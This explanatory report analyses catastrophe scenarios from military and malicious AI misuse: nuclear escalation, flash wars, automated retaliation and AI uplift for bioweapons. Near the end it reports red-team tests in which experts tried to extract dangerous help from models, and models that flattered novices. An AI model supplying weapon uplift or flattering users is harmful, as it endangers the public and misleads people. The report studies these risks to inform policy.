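# Military and Malicious Misuse of AI as Routes to Catastrophe: The Scenarios, Their Assumptions and Their Weak Points

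## How a catastrophe scenario is built from a harmful use of AI

People could cause mass death with artificial intelligence in two main ways. First, armed forces can build AI into weapons and into the software that analyses sensor data and ranks options for commanders. An error or misjudgement involving these systems could turn a limited conflict into a far larger one, at worst a nuclear war. Second, terrorists, criminals and small state programmes can use AI to obtain means of killing that were previously out of their reach. Researchers worry most about language models, which are AI systems, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, plan and write.

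Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so the debate relies on scenarios, which are written accounts of how one event might lead to another until very many people are dead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios have to be written before anyone estimates probabilities. Regulators can ask how often a new drug damages the liver because doctors know what liver damage looks like, but nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has described. American insurers already use scenarios for terrorism, through a federal programme that sends them a detailed account of an invented attack on Atlanta and asks what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues expect such exercises to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because writing out the steps to a feared outcome makes it easier to doubt a particular one.

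### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that follows from what people choose to do with an AI system, whereas an accident is harm that nobody chose, as when a missile-warning program mistakes a flock of birds for an attack. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. Misuse does not require loss of control, since the system may do exactly what its user wants.

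Military scenarios can have features of both misuse and accident. A government chooses to install the software and put its forces on alert, but it may not intend the war that follows. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) class bioterrorism as malicious use, which they call an intentional cause. They class autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated retaliation under an "AI race", which they call a structural cause. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin defines misuse more broadly, to include every catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, even an unintended war, and excludes only cases in which an AI system works against its operators. Martin's definition is more useful for asking how people's use of AI could end in mass death, because an unintended war can kill as many people as a planned one.

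A catastrophe is harm on the scale of about a million deaths or more, and extinction is the death of every human being. The two terms often appear together but differ enormously in scale. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, and a war that killed a billion people would leave some seven billion alive. Writers also use different thresholds for catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, refers to several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global order, while models of cyberattack usually measure harm in dollars. The common term "existential risk" is broader than extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia.

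### The parts of a scenario

Whatever the weapon, a scenario needs an actor, a motive, something the AI can do, a physical means of harm, a failure of the defences that would normally stop it, and a way for local harm to become mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story that has all six. An extremist group has wanted for years to kill large numbers of people but lacks the expertise. A biotechnology company's AI model that can design a virus leaks onto the internet. The group makes the virus and gets past the legal and monitoring obstacles. The disease spreads silently for months before most victims fall ill, so health authorities detect it only after millions have caught it.

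The step from local to mass harm is easy to overlook. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult's motive as bringing about the end of the world. The cult had the weapon, and no one stopped the attack, which killed thirteen people and injured thousands. The harm reached little further than the fumes and the clothing that carried them, because a chemical does not reproduce.

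A military scenario has the same parts, but the details differ. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", a spiral of automated attack and counter-attack too fast for people to interrupt. The actors are states, each may be acting in self-defence, and they have had the physical means, nuclear weapons, for decades. AI adds speed and error. Nuclear states have the means to cause a catastrophe but not the intent, the reverse of a terrorist group. Claims about terrorists therefore depend on evidence about skills, materials and police work, while claims about war depend on evidence about how commanders and their software behave under pressure.

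Chin breaks each scenario into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For biological and chemical weapons the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the knowledge as no more than a hazard because the same knowledge helps medical research. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make a related complaint about AI companies, whose safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and not for the risk that results. Their own method, which they tested on cyberattacks, puts the parts into one expression:

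*Yearly risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success*

The first step is to choose an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks alone, standard lists of the three give 560 combinations, which Murray and colleagues narrowed by asking what has happened before, what is plausible, and where a language model would help most. Escalation scenarios fit the expression less well because it counts attempts, and nobody attempts an accidental war. The natural count for them would be crises per decade.

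### Multiplying the steps

A pathway is an ordered series of steps from an AI capability to a large-scale harm, each of which must happen. Its probability is therefore a product:

*P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …*

The upright bar reads "given". Each factor is the chance of a step on the supposition that all the earlier ones have already happened.

A catastrophe scenario can be quite unlikely as a whole even if each step sounds as likely as not. For example, an invented pathway might have five steps: a group bent on mass murder gets hold of a capable model, the model supplies the knowledge the group lacked, the group makes a working weapon, nobody stops the attack, and the harm spreads to a million people. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%.

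Estimating each step by itself and then multiplying the results gives the wrong answer if the steps are connected. Suppose that half of all such groups are competent and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half are incompetent and pass 10% of the time. Averaged across all groups, the chance of passing any one step is still 50%. But a group that has passed the first step is probably a competent one, so its chance at the second is 82%, and its chance rises further with each step it passes. The chance that a randomly chosen group passes all five steps is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. That is more than nine times the 3% obtained by multiplying five separate 50% chances. Correlation can also lower the overall chance, because a group that recruits more specialists gets better at making a weapon but becomes easier for the police to find.

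*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which applies the same arithmetic to a different danger, suggests that people miss this because it is hard to imagine properly how their view of the world would change if the earlier steps had come true. The essay also warns that the answer can depend on how finely someone divides the scenario. People hesitate to call any step near-certain, so every added step lowers the product. Ten steps at 50% give 0.1%. If those ten were just the earlier five split in two, each would need a chance of about 71% to keep the total at 3%. But a very short list can hide how much has to happen. Murray and colleagues split a step only until an expert can estimate it, and leave out anything that would help an attacker but isn't essential.

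The product also covers only one route, and several routes may lead to the same harm. If ten independent routes each have a 3.125% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96875¹⁰, or about 27%. Real routes share steps, which lowers the total. If all ten depend on the same first step, and that step has a 50% chance, the figure falls to about 24%, and adding more routes that depend on that step can never raise it above 50%. Showing that one scenario is improbable therefore does not show that the harm is improbable. Listing many scenarios also shows little if they all depend on the same unlikely event.

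Very small probabilities reached by multiplication deserve extra suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and points out that the report's argument may contain a hidden flaw. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and the true risk in that case is one in a thousand, then the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

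### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best tools available without it, so measuring it requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Suppose 25 of 100 volunteers with a language model complete a hard laboratory exercise. If 20 of 100 volunteers with only a search engine also complete it, the uplift is five percentage points; if only two do, it is 23. Bengio and colleagues call such experiments uplift studies and explain that good ones are rare because a realistic test of help with a biological or chemical weapon could breach national security law or an international treaty. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and then have to argue that the result also applies to weapons.

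How much danger a scenario attributes to AI depends heavily on the baseline. A comparison with a person who has no tools at all would make any AI system look dangerous. Uplift studies commonly compare people using the model with people who have only internet access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues to cyberattacks, starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI.

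Evidence that a group used AI therefore does not show that AI made the difference. A group that would have succeeded with a textbook gains nothing important from a chatbot, even if investigators later find a thousand questions in its chat history. Cybercrime already provides examples. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues assessed whether AI had contributed to recent trends in the main types of cyberattack. One category included ransomware against industrial firms, which rose 87% in a year by one count. They found real signs of AI assistance in that category but judged its contribution limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection may also explain part of any recorded rise.

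But they added that some of the attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. AI can provide uplift by increasing the number of people who try, even if it doesn't change what the most capable of them can do. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts how AI affects each term of the expression, from the number of actors to the damage per success. A study of skill alone would miss most of these terms.

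### How the scenarios entered the debate

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. The report looked about five years ahead and sorted threats into digital, physical and political domains. Its central argument was that once software does work that used to need skilled people, more actors can attack more targets more often. Biological weapons had no domain of their own. Brundage and colleagues also left out conflicts that spiral out of control through ever-faster autonomous weapons. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent", but limited the report to people who set out to do harm.

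The risk of extinction from AI became front-page news on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It called for the world to treat this risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not describe how AI could cause extinction. Critics replied that the statement drew attention away from harms already under way, and some suspected a publicity exercise. In June, the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, from the same organisation, described how catastrophe could come about, covering both terrorist and military uses of AI.

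The literature on military and malicious uses of AI soon split again. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), excluded lethal autonomous weapons on the ground that other forums deal with them. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, has chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks but none on military use. Most of the evidence on AI and nuclear weapons comes instead from researchers in strategy and arms control, who ask different questions and run different experiments.

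### What each pathway assumes

The four pathways below differ more in their assumptions than in their expected timing. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss versions of all four. Martin expects bioweapons and cyberattacks to become dangerous soonest, and autonomous drones and automated command later, but describes the ratings behind the survey as first intuitions.

| Pathway | What AI contributes | Assumptions that must all hold |
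|---|---|---|
| Nuclear escalation | Faster or mistaken warning, advice or retaliation | Armed forces let AI shape decisions in a crisis; an error or false alarm occurs at a bad moment; commanders accept it or have no time to check; the other side answers in kind; the exchange does not stop early |
| Autonomous drones | Finding and attacking people without an operator for each weapon | An actor can field enormous numbers and is willing to kill indiscriminately; the drones get past defences; defenders do not adapt; the supply lasts, since drones do not multiply by themselves |
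| Cyberattack | Finding weaknesses and running many attacks at once | The attack reaches systems that control physical infrastructure; many fail together; repair takes so long that people die in great numbers, or the victim answers with war, perhaps against the wrong state |
| Biological and chemical attack | Knowledge and practical advice that the group lacked | A group wants mass death; AI supplies what was missing; the group obtains materials and does the hands-on work; the weapon works outside the laboratory; a pathogen outruns public health measures, or a chemical reaches a vast number of people directly |

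## The case that AI in armed forces could lead to nuclear war

AI could help cause a catastrophe just by making nuclear war more likely. Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, and an American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) doubt that autonomous weapons alone will kill a million people in the near future. They see much more danger in AI that armed forces use in, around or against nuclear weapons.

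Most writers on the subject share that worry. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and got several hundred results. Apart from work on arms control and the US military's own views, the prevailing view was negative, mainly because the writers feared escalation (a step to a more violent or more threatening level of conflict), especially if unintended.

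James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy whose classification Maas and colleagues adopt, separates intentional from unintentional escalation. A state escalates intentionally if it knowingly raises the stakes for gain, for example by firing first because it expects to destroy the enemy's arsenal. Unintentional escalation is inadvertent if leaders act on wrong information, accidental if human and machine failures lead to nuclear use without a properly informed decision, and catalytic if a third party provokes a war between two others. A safeguard against one form may not help with another. For example, a rule that only the president can order a launch guards against accidents, but it doesn't prevent the president from ordering one because of false information.

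### What armed forces use AI for in late 2026

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The Pentagon is concentrating its AI work elsewhere. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear work was continuing, such as AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. They have warned since 2024 about careless use of AI in nuclear forces, so they have no obvious reason to understate the Pentagon's nuclear work on AI.

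In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that this made targeting much faster, and cites a *Washington Post* report on the use of AI from Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. But armies also hit the wrong buildings before they had AI, so the strike supports that point only if the software led people to check less carefully.

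Software that leaves the final choice to a commander in this way is called a decision-support system. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a nuclear role for such tools as an "emerging reality". It uses a broader definition of that role than Scharre and Depp do, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. It includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and anything else that could affect how leaders interpret a warning, even outside the nuclear chain of command. The broader definition is a better guide to where errors could enter, since a president in a nuclear crisis would depend on many of the same analysts as in a conventional one. Still, choosing targets for a bombing campaign is several steps away from influencing a nuclear decision.

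Countries' current priorities may change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks they take with AI in the nuclear domain depend partly on what they believe about the technology's progress. A government that expects its rivals to gain a decisive advantage might adopt a system before testing it properly.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far a supplier can limit military use of its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in March 2026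 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work.

Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck one down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could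 die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The law did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling too.

If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier whose model or terms might restrict its operations, so company policies are a weak safeguard against risky military uses. However, the dispute was not about nuclear launch, and neither ruling settles how much autonomy a weapon should have.

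### A false warning with minutes to decide

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. In that time satellites or radars have to detect the launch, software has to classify it, and officers have to judge whether it is real. The head of state then has minutes to choose between firing before the missiles land and waiting to see whether they do.

AI could introduce errors at several of these points. It could mistake something harmless for a missile, or describe a real event misleadingly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives the example of software that detects signs of missile fuelling. The software could report "fueling", which is what it has detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion about intentions. Officers may also accept a system's output despite conflicting evidence, a tendency psychologists call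 automation bias. Maas and colleagues warn that a third party could exploit confusion about what is happening to set two nuclear states against each other.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because the system showed oddly few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them. Depp and Scharre write that he reported a malfunction, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. In both accounts, he did not tell his superiors that an attack was under way.

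The incident shows that an automated warning can be badly wrong and that a person who understands the context can correct it, but not that Petrov's decision was all that prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, and nobody knows how likely that was. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that a report could have led to immediate retaliation. The faulty system was also not AI in the modern sense. A program could check both of Petrov's reasons for doubt, the small number of missiles and the lack of confirmation from radar, if its designers had thought of them beforehand, but false alarms that no designer has imagined are a harder problem.

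False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack but has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in any year. If the chance of a real attack in a calm year is one in a thousand, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. Now suppose that during a crisis, leaders put the chance of an attack that week at 10%. The chance of a false alarm in a single week is only about 0.2%, so if the alarm sounds, they should conclude that it is about 98% likely to be real. If they had overestimated the danger and the alarm is false, they will be almost certain of an attack that is not happening. A better system would give fewer false alarms, but officers would have good reason to trust it more and might be less ready to question the few that remained.

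A false warning can start a war only if leaders are willing to fire on a warning alone and nothing exposes the error in time. The main technical objection is that independent checks already exist and AI could strengthen them. The United States uses two separate sensing methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars, to confirm a possible attack. Agahi describes software that the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, calls a ban on all AI in nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" because of what AI could do for early warning, though he would keep AI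 out of the decision to use the weapons.

Pessimists reply that nobody can train or test such software on a real nuclear attack between two nuclear-armed powers. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two independent algorithms trained on different data. That would help if the two tended to fail for different reasons. It would help less with a genuine launch, since both algorithms could identify the missile correctly and still leave leaders to guess its purpose. AI therefore seems more likely to reduce errors in detecting launches than errors in judging the intent behind them.

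### Fighting that outruns human restraint

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz use it to illustrate how machines can do damage before people have time to notice and correct a mistake. The market recovered, but nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the military version a "flash war". Suppose two rivals have automated their drones, air defences or cyber operations because each fears being slower than the other. One side's system misclassifies a harmless manoeuvre as an attack, and each response is 20% more violent than the one before. After ten responses the violence is about six times its original level. The two governments have ten days to stop the fighting before it reaches that level if each response takes a day,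 but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. Automation can therefore make a conflict harder to stop even if it makes neither side more aggressive.

For a runaway conventional battle to lead to nuclear war, it has to involve nuclear forces. This could happen through equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear operations. Maas and colleagues warn that a state could interpret a cyberattack on such equipment as an attack on its nuclear command system. The danger varies by country. Britain's nuclear command system does not support conventional operations, so an attacker is less likely to hit it by mistake, whereas some Chinese forces serve both purposes.

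AI could also lead to nuclear war through a direct attack on a nuclear site. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could hit infrastructure related to nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. It says India launched an attack of this kind during its 2025 war with Pakistan. If that description is right, the attack supports both sides of the argument, because India hit such a site in a limited war but Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

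Strategists have long discussed a "stability–instability paradox", the idea that fear of mutual destruction restrains nuclear war but leaves room for smaller conflicts. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional scenarios to challenge the usual version of this theory for wars in which both sides use AI. Such scenarios can show how a small war might grow, but they provide little evidence of how often that would happen. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* observes that international talks on autonomous weapons have focused on violations of the laws of war, and much less on nuclear risk.

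The scenario fails if people can intervene before the fighting turns nuclear. No state is known to have connected its automated battlefield systems to nuclear launch, so somebody would have to make a separate decision to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision. Physical distance also slows a war down, because ships, aircraft and even missiles take far longer to reach their targets than a trade takes to reach a financial exchange.

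Those who fear machine-speed escalation can accept all this and still worry about the situation leaders would face by the time they had to decide. Leaders might learn of the fighting only after heavy losses. The Arms Control Association fears that they would then choose from a list of machine-generated options that left out the more creative ways to end the crisis. Experiments with language models in simulated crises have some bearing on this fear. Maas and colleagues add that a government could act hastily merely because it believed AI let its rival act faster, even if nobody had deployed the technology. The Arms Control Association proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has observed it from start to finish, and for now the evidence of runaway fighting between armies is mostly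 an analogy with financial markets.

### Finding the weapons meant to survive

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and missiles on trucks by moving around. As long as enough of these weapons would survive, a state that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return.

AI could undermine this arrangement by making hidden weapons easier to find. Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper naval drones could track nuclear-armed submarines, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that high-resolution satellite imagery could expose concealed nuclear facilities. A state that believed it had located all of its rival's weapons might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis. The rival, suspecting this, might fire first to avoid losing its weapons. Less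 drastically, it might put its missiles on higher alert or give local commanders authority to launch, which would leave less time to recognise a false warning.

The danger does not depend on either side judging the other correctly. A drone that lingers near a submarine base may only be keeping watch, but the submarines' owner cannot be sure that it is not preparing for an attack.

A state that fears for its existing nuclear forces may also build riskier ones. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would reportedly carry a nuclear weapon to the United States in retaliation for an attack. Depp and Scharre see a danger in any uncrewed nuclear vehicle that can go on patrol and return. A government that launches a missile has already decided to attack, but it could send out a drone and lose control of it before deciding to attack. In 2017, a small US Army drone lost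 contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

An attacker would have to expect to destroy almost every weapon, which is extremely difficult at sea. Suppose a country has ten nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to kill millions of people. The attacker would also have to track all ten continuously, sink them at nearly the same moment, and destroy any missiles and bombers the country kept on land.

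That calculation is reassuring only if each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A discovery that made one submarine visible might expose the whole fleet at once, and then ten would be little safer than one. Even without such a discovery, a state with a single submarine on patrol has little margin of safety. ChinaTalk describes transparent oceans as something future AI might bring about.

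Missiles on trucks pose a different technical problem, because software that recognises objects in satellite images needs many reliable examples to learn from, and good images of mobile launchers are scarce. Maas and colleagues report that some researchers consider this a lasting obstacle. Defenders can also use decoys. Depp and Scharre expect that well-designed AI could make second-strike forces more resilient.

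These objections weaken the scenario of a deliberate first strike more than that of a panicked one. A rational attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, whereas a frightened defender may strike first if it merely doubts that its forces would survive an attack. An estimated 65% chance that at least one submarine would survive might deter the attacker and still alarm the country that owns the submarines.

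### Automated retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to ensure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Once someone activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked for a working link to the leadership and waited a set time for a signal. If no signal came, it transferred launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. By this account Perimeter was only partly automatic, since the officer still had to act. Russian officials said in 2011 that it was "combat ready" and in 2018 that it had been "improved".

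Perimeter could have made leaders less likely to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow can take longer to think. But an accident that set off the sensors and cut communications could leave a junior officer to decide whether to start a nuclear war, probably believing that Moscow had been destroyed. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have nevertheless called for a US version to deter attacks on Washington.

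Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive reason to automate. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. They compare such threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can win, provided that the other driver sees it happen. Put simply, a government facing a nuclear threat has reason to back down if:

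*perceived chance of a nuclear attack × harm from the attack > value of standing firm*

Handing the launch decision to a computer could increase the first term, because a computer has no fear of retaliation.

They tested the idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support defying it.

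| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference, at about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% without automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 percentage points lower |
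| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Members of the public each read one version. Each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs. In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz also told people explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later two experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. After that change, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

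The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory, which predicted that automation would make them back down by making the threat more believable. Automation did make them less willing to cross the line, but they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates for an automated system, or may have thought the system would make it easier to explain a retreat to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automation made the threats more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, though only the second was true of the MPs.

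Automation also did not guarantee that a threat would work. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of people still supported crossing the line. But the threat also did Russia less harm than expected, since automating it did not significantly increase people's support for military spending. The results are decent evidence that an automated threat can frighten people somewhat more than an ordinary one, but they do not show that any government would be willing to build the system.

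A leader who wanted this advantage would have to give up control and convince the enemy of it. Convincing the enemy is the main technical difficulty, because a rival cannot see from outside whether the software has a secret override. The experiments removed this problem by using a scenario in which British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that complete certainty may be unnecessary, since even a modest chance that the system is real makes it more dangerous to treat the threat as a bluff.

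The system would also have to recognise its trigger without mistakes. If it fired on a false alarm, its owner would start the war the threat was meant to prevent. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in fully automating nuclear launch, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control, though Russia has not. Even the Soviet Union, which built Perimeter for use after its leaders were dead, left the launch to an officer.

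## The case that AI gives small groups the means of mass killing

No terrorist group has ever had the means to kill millions of people. The argument that AI could change this starts with the observation that people who want to kill on a huge scale have rarely had the scientific skill to attempt it. If AI supplied that skill, they might gain the means.

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suspects that the desire to kill many people and the ability to do it are negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who commits a school shooting usually has none of these. With an AI expert to guide every step, the loner would have the biologist's abilities but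 would still lack the temperament and career that restrain the biologist.

A hypothetical country of 100 million adults shows how much the risk could grow if AI spread the skill needed for mass killing. Suppose one adult in 10,000 would kill a vast number of people if they could, and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the country has 10,000 people with the will, 10,000 with the skill and, on average, one person with both. If the traits are negatively correlated, it probably has nobody with both. Now suppose AI gives the skill to one adult in 100, including one in 100 of those with the will, while the number with the will stays the same. The country then has 100 people with both.

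Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei. He replies that anyone who succeeds at an attack that requires great ability will be able, even if most people with the motive are not. He also accepts that there are exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who tried to produce biological weapons and failed. Amodei thinks producing such weapons was too hard even for these people at the time and has since become easier.

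Before chatbots became a concern, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was already warning that the spread of biotechnology could give small groups the means of mass killing. In written evidence to the US Congress, Esvelt (2021) said that no actor, as far as anyone knew, had a credible pandemic weapon, but that "thousands" were likely to acquire one in the near future. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble some viruses, and that a typical advance from a leading laboratory comes within reach of undergraduates in about five years and high-school students in 12 or 13. But nobody had yet identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic, and Esvelt's forecast depended on somebody doing so and publishing it.

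Language models entered this argument in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) described a course at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of conversation is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the students obtained only text and nobody tested whether they could have done anything with it.

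### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. AI models reach the level of human experts in the relevant science.
2. Their help is good enough for people who lack the skill themselves.
3. Safeguards fail, or capable models without safeguards become available.
4. Some of the people who can get this help want mass death and persist in seeking it.
5. Defences do not improve fast enough to prevent an attack or contain it.

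The evidence for expert-level knowledge is strong, at least for written answers. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, tested models on laboratory problems that were meant to require hands-on experience. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists. Amodei complains that sceptics have kept changing their objection, from arguing in 2023 that models added nothing to a Google search to arguing later that models offered theory without practical help. He has a point about the first objection, but its failure doesn't refute the second.

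Whether the help works for unskilled people is much less certain. Amodei fears that a model could act something like technical support, guiding a person of average ability through a process for weeks or months and correcting mistakes as they occur. He believes that models without safeguards are nearing the point where they could take someone with a science or engineering degree, though not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. But Transformer reports on tests in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from models. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, because the models flattered them, left out detail and judged strategy badly. A laboratory trial with novices also found no significant benefit from models of mid-2025.

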